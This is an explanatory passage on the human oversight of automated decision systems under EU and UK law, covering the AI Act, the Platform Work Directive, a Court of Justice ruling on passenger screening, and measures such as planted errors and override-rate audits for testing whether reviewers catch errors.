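Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can interpret a system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, does not mention its input. A benefits officer may understand what a score means and still not see that the software read a family's income as zero. Providers may also lack information about their own systems. Punzi and colleagues describe a provider that builds recruitment software on another company's language model and may struggle to learn enough about the model to inform employers. More explanation does not always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites, wrong treatment recommendations did the most damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

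An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the job. An operator watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles has lost self-control in this sense if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, however conscientious she is. The AI Act addresses this problem only through awareness of automation bias and an undefined duty to support overseers.

Fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the Act, which regulates conduct rather than motives. The omission matters because organisations shape intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to identify supposed benefit overpayments. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. They had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice. A recruiter who must both find the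 strongest candidates and watch for unfairness faces a milder version of this problem, because inviting a candidate the tool underrated may look like failing at the first task.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's heavy fines encourage people to comply. The fines affect the recruiter's intentions only if her employer responds by changing her targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the work more motivating, but accepts that design cannot stop someone with conflicting interests. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws more broadly for neglecting the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organisation's governance.

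### Rules that go further

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is a labour law that protects overseers from their employers at companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Article 10(2) requires these platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, including to override automated decisions, and they have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when doing this work.

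Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act has such a rule. The rule would have given the Polish job-centre clerks an answer to managers who discouraged changes, but it may be hard to enforce, because a manager can give an overseer worse shifts without saying why. When a driver claims that a platform dismissed him for using his rights, the directive can require the platform to prove otherwise, but it does not expressly do the same for overseers.

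Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much, "shall be taken by a human being". There is no exception for contracts or consent. Because the rule covers suspensions, a platform could not argue that a temporary block is too minor to count, an argument one Dutch court accepted in Uber's case. However, the directive does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision. A platform could assign an employee to click "suspend" 400 times a day, and courts would again have to decide whether her involvement was real. She may also lack the guarantees of training and protection, which apply to people who oversee and evaluate the systems.

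Workers can also ask for a review of any decision "taken or supported by" an automated system, so they need not show that the decision was fully automated. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, while a controller under the GDPR has at least a month. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, a deadline that may pass before the worker complains. The right to review does not cover self-employed people whom another EU law treats as business users. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

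Most workers cannot use these rights yet. A directive needs national legislation, and a courier generally cannot enforce one directly against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass that legislation. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four countries missed the deadline.

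In June 2022 the Court of Justice said more about how a reviewer should decide. Its ruling in case C-817/19 concerned the EU law that lets police units screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The law already required someone to review each automated match individually. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified. It held that member states must lay down "clear and precise rules" to guide the reviewers, and that the units must set "objective review criteria" for checking whether a match is sound and whether the screening discriminates. Reviewers must document their work. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human control, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged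 someone.

This judgment adds to epistemic access, because a reviewer with criteria knows what to look for. An officer told only to "check the match" may compare just a name and a date of birth. The ruling concerns police screening, where the intrusion into privacy is serious, and does not directly bind a bank or an employer. But they could write criteria with little effort, and doing so would also help a court see whether anyone applied them.

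The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers the right to demand human intervention if the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Under this wording, OQ could have asked her lender for a review without first proving that Schufa's score had decided her case. She could also have asked for an explanation and given her view. The directive does not specify how qualified the reviewer must be or how much time to spend on a case, so it gives more people access to a review without making the review better.

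Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines solely automated decisions more clearly than the GDPR but restricts them less. It writes the regulators' test into statute: a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also lets organisations take most solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data without relying on one of the GDPR's three exceptions, provided they offer safeguards such as human intervention. A British lender therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, and its customers depend more on the review afterwards.

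### Proof before use

These rules all assume that a trained and protected reviewer will do the job well. Ben Green would require public agencies to provide evidence, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed overseers can do what the agency expects of them. The agency would publish its case, and the public or its representatives would decide whether to approve the system.

An agency could get such evidence by having its staff review old cases with known answers, then comparing the results with the system's unreviewed outputs. The trial would have to be fairly large. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 200 cases contain about ten errors. If staff catch six of them, their true detection rate might be between roughly 30% and 85%. To narrow that range to 50–70%, the agency would need about 100 errors, which means about 2,000 cases. It could save time by adding errors to the sample, but people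 find errors more easily when errors are common, so the trial would probably overstate the staff's detection rate.

Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing institutions to allow for the risk that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Under his six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, organisations would justify each system in a detailed report. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, make decisions with others, and have narrow mandates. People affected could challenge the oversight in court, and organisations would publish how it works, including test results.

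Of the proposals here, this one addresses fitting intentions most directly, because it does not depend on finding virtuous overseers. A recruiter who rotates out after a year has less time to adopt her employer's habits or the tool's patterns, but she also takes her experience with her, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did. Collective decisions help less if everyone in a firm puts its interests before fairness, as many professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did, because an added colleague will have the same priorities. The EDPS raises this objection, and Laux himself presents his principles as scaffolding, not a guarantee.

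The EDPS's paper recommends outside audits that examine the reviewers as well as the software, and standard measures of how well oversight works. It also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decision is automated and add safeguards accordingly. That would remove much of the advantage of employing a token reviewer. However, the paper does not interpret the law, and no organisation has to adopt the presumption.

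The EDPS's later checklist for EU institutions turns some of these ideas into working rules. Operators should be able to halt a whole system "without risk of reprisal" if they suspect a wider fault, much as the Platform Work Directive requires for platforms. The EDPS also wants a documented way to settle disagreements between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports very high confidence; without one, the easiest way to end the disagreement is to accept the output.

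### Measures that an employer can test

A recruiter could record her own view of a candidate before seeing the tool's score. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who think *through* it, whose judgement would not have the same content without the system. Only someone in the first position can provide an independent check, which is a reason to try this approach.

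Evidence is mixed on whether making people think before they rely on an AI's advice improves oversight. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked the designs that forced them to think least. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

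Suppose recording her own judgement first raises an officer's detection rate from 40% to 60%, but also raises her false override rate from 1% to 3%. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she used to correct 20 of them and wrongly override about 10 correct ones. Now she corrects 30 and wrongly overrides about 29, so her review has almost no net benefit. Recording a judgement first is therefore most promising when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, and an employer should measure both rates before making it compulsory.

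**Planted errors.** Airport screening shows how to plant errors in live work without hurting anyone. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether she caught them. A benefits office could plant errors in the same way, using invented applicants. No real family would depend on the answer, so this would avoid the danger that led Spain's AI supervisor to confine deliberate errors to test environments.

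Laboratory work partly supports the idea. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they received full feedback. Rarity had made people more inclined to answer "nothing there", not less able to see the targets, and the practice reversed that inclination. But a reviewer who becomes more inclined to report errors may also report more that do not exist. Planted errors also cover only the faults that someone thought to plant, so officers who practise on misread incomes may get no better at noticing a new kind of fault.

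Caseload limits give reviewers time but don't ensure that they use it well. It may be better to spend more time on some cases than others. Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving people longer on cases where the AI was unsure, and explaining why, helped them disagree with it when it was wrong.

Focusing review on the cases about which the system is least certain can save a lot of time. A council that spends ten minutes on each of 3,000 monthly claims needs 500 hours, or more than three full-time officers. If it spends ten minutes on each of the 600 least certain claims and one minute on each of the rest, it needs 140 hours. But high-confidence results can also be wrong, so the council would have to give a random sample of them a full review to discover those errors.

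**Tracking overrides and outcomes.** The override rate is easy to collect, but it combines justified and mistaken overrides:

override rate = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share right × false override rate)

An employer that knows only the left side cannot work out the three unknown quantities on the right. Each of these offices overrides ten outputs in 1,000:

| Office | Wrong outputs | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors left |
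|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

Office A has an excellent system and excellent reviewers. Office B's reviewers miss nine errors in ten, and Office C would do better without reviewers. Real figures are uncertain in the same way. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but the tool might have been right in most of those cases. In the passenger data case, reviewers rejected at least five matches out of six, which suggests that they were checking and that the software was poor.

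An employer needs at least two more measurements to tell these situations apart. First, someone who has not seen the system's outputs can decide a random sample of the cases, which gives an estimate of how many outputs were wrong. Second, the employer can plant errors to estimate the detection rate. The employer can then calculate the false override rate, or check it by auditing the overrides. Making the override rate a target would make it less reliable as a measure, because staff could meet the target by rejecting outputs at random. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

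Outcomes would be even better evidence. A lender can learn whether applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random group of those just below its threshold. It has to bear some losses, and the method is unacceptable where a wrong approval could injure someone.

### The cost, and systems that nobody can oversee

Good oversight can use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The blind re-checks, invented cases and slower reviews all need staff, and applicants may wait longer or pay more. Speed also sometimes protects people. Under the Platform Work Directive, someone must be on duty overnight to suspend a hijacked account. A large platform can afford a night shift, but a small one may find this hard.

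These costs do not justify keeping a cheap review that has no effect. If a trial shows that reviewers do not improve the results, the organisation can improve the reviewers' conditions, improve the system or stop using the system. In the meantime, it should not count the reviewers as a safeguard.

The EDPS goes further and argues that some systems should be banned outright because no reviewer can correct their flaws. Its example is emotion recognition in recruitment. The AI Act already bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The argument concerns systems whose purpose or scientific basis is unsound, and would hold even if overseers had all the time and information they wanted.

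The EDPS also advises against deploying any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This is a sensible warning sign, but applying it as a rule would exclude too many systems. The Court of Justice allowed the passenger-screening software on strict conditions even though it was usually wrong about the people it flagged, since a match was only a lead until someone had reviewed it. Frequent correction is much more worrying if a wrong output takes effect before anyone can correct it.

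Some systems should be legal even though they are too fast for human review. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. People can set limits on the braking in advance, but nobody can correct it in time. Banning it for that reason would make roads more dangerous. Emergency braking is justified by evidence that it is safe without a reviewer.

The same standard could apply elsewhere. An organisation that cannot show that its reviewers catch errors would have to justify its system as if nobody checked it. The hospital would need pumps with an automatic dose limit. A council whose officers caught one wrongful refusal in ten would have to show that its software was accurate enough to refuse people housing benefit without review, or give the decision back to caseworkers.

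Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can *effectively* oversee them. Arguably, a system that no realistic overseer could manage should therefore not reach the market. But no provision requires the deployer to run a trial that would identify such a system.
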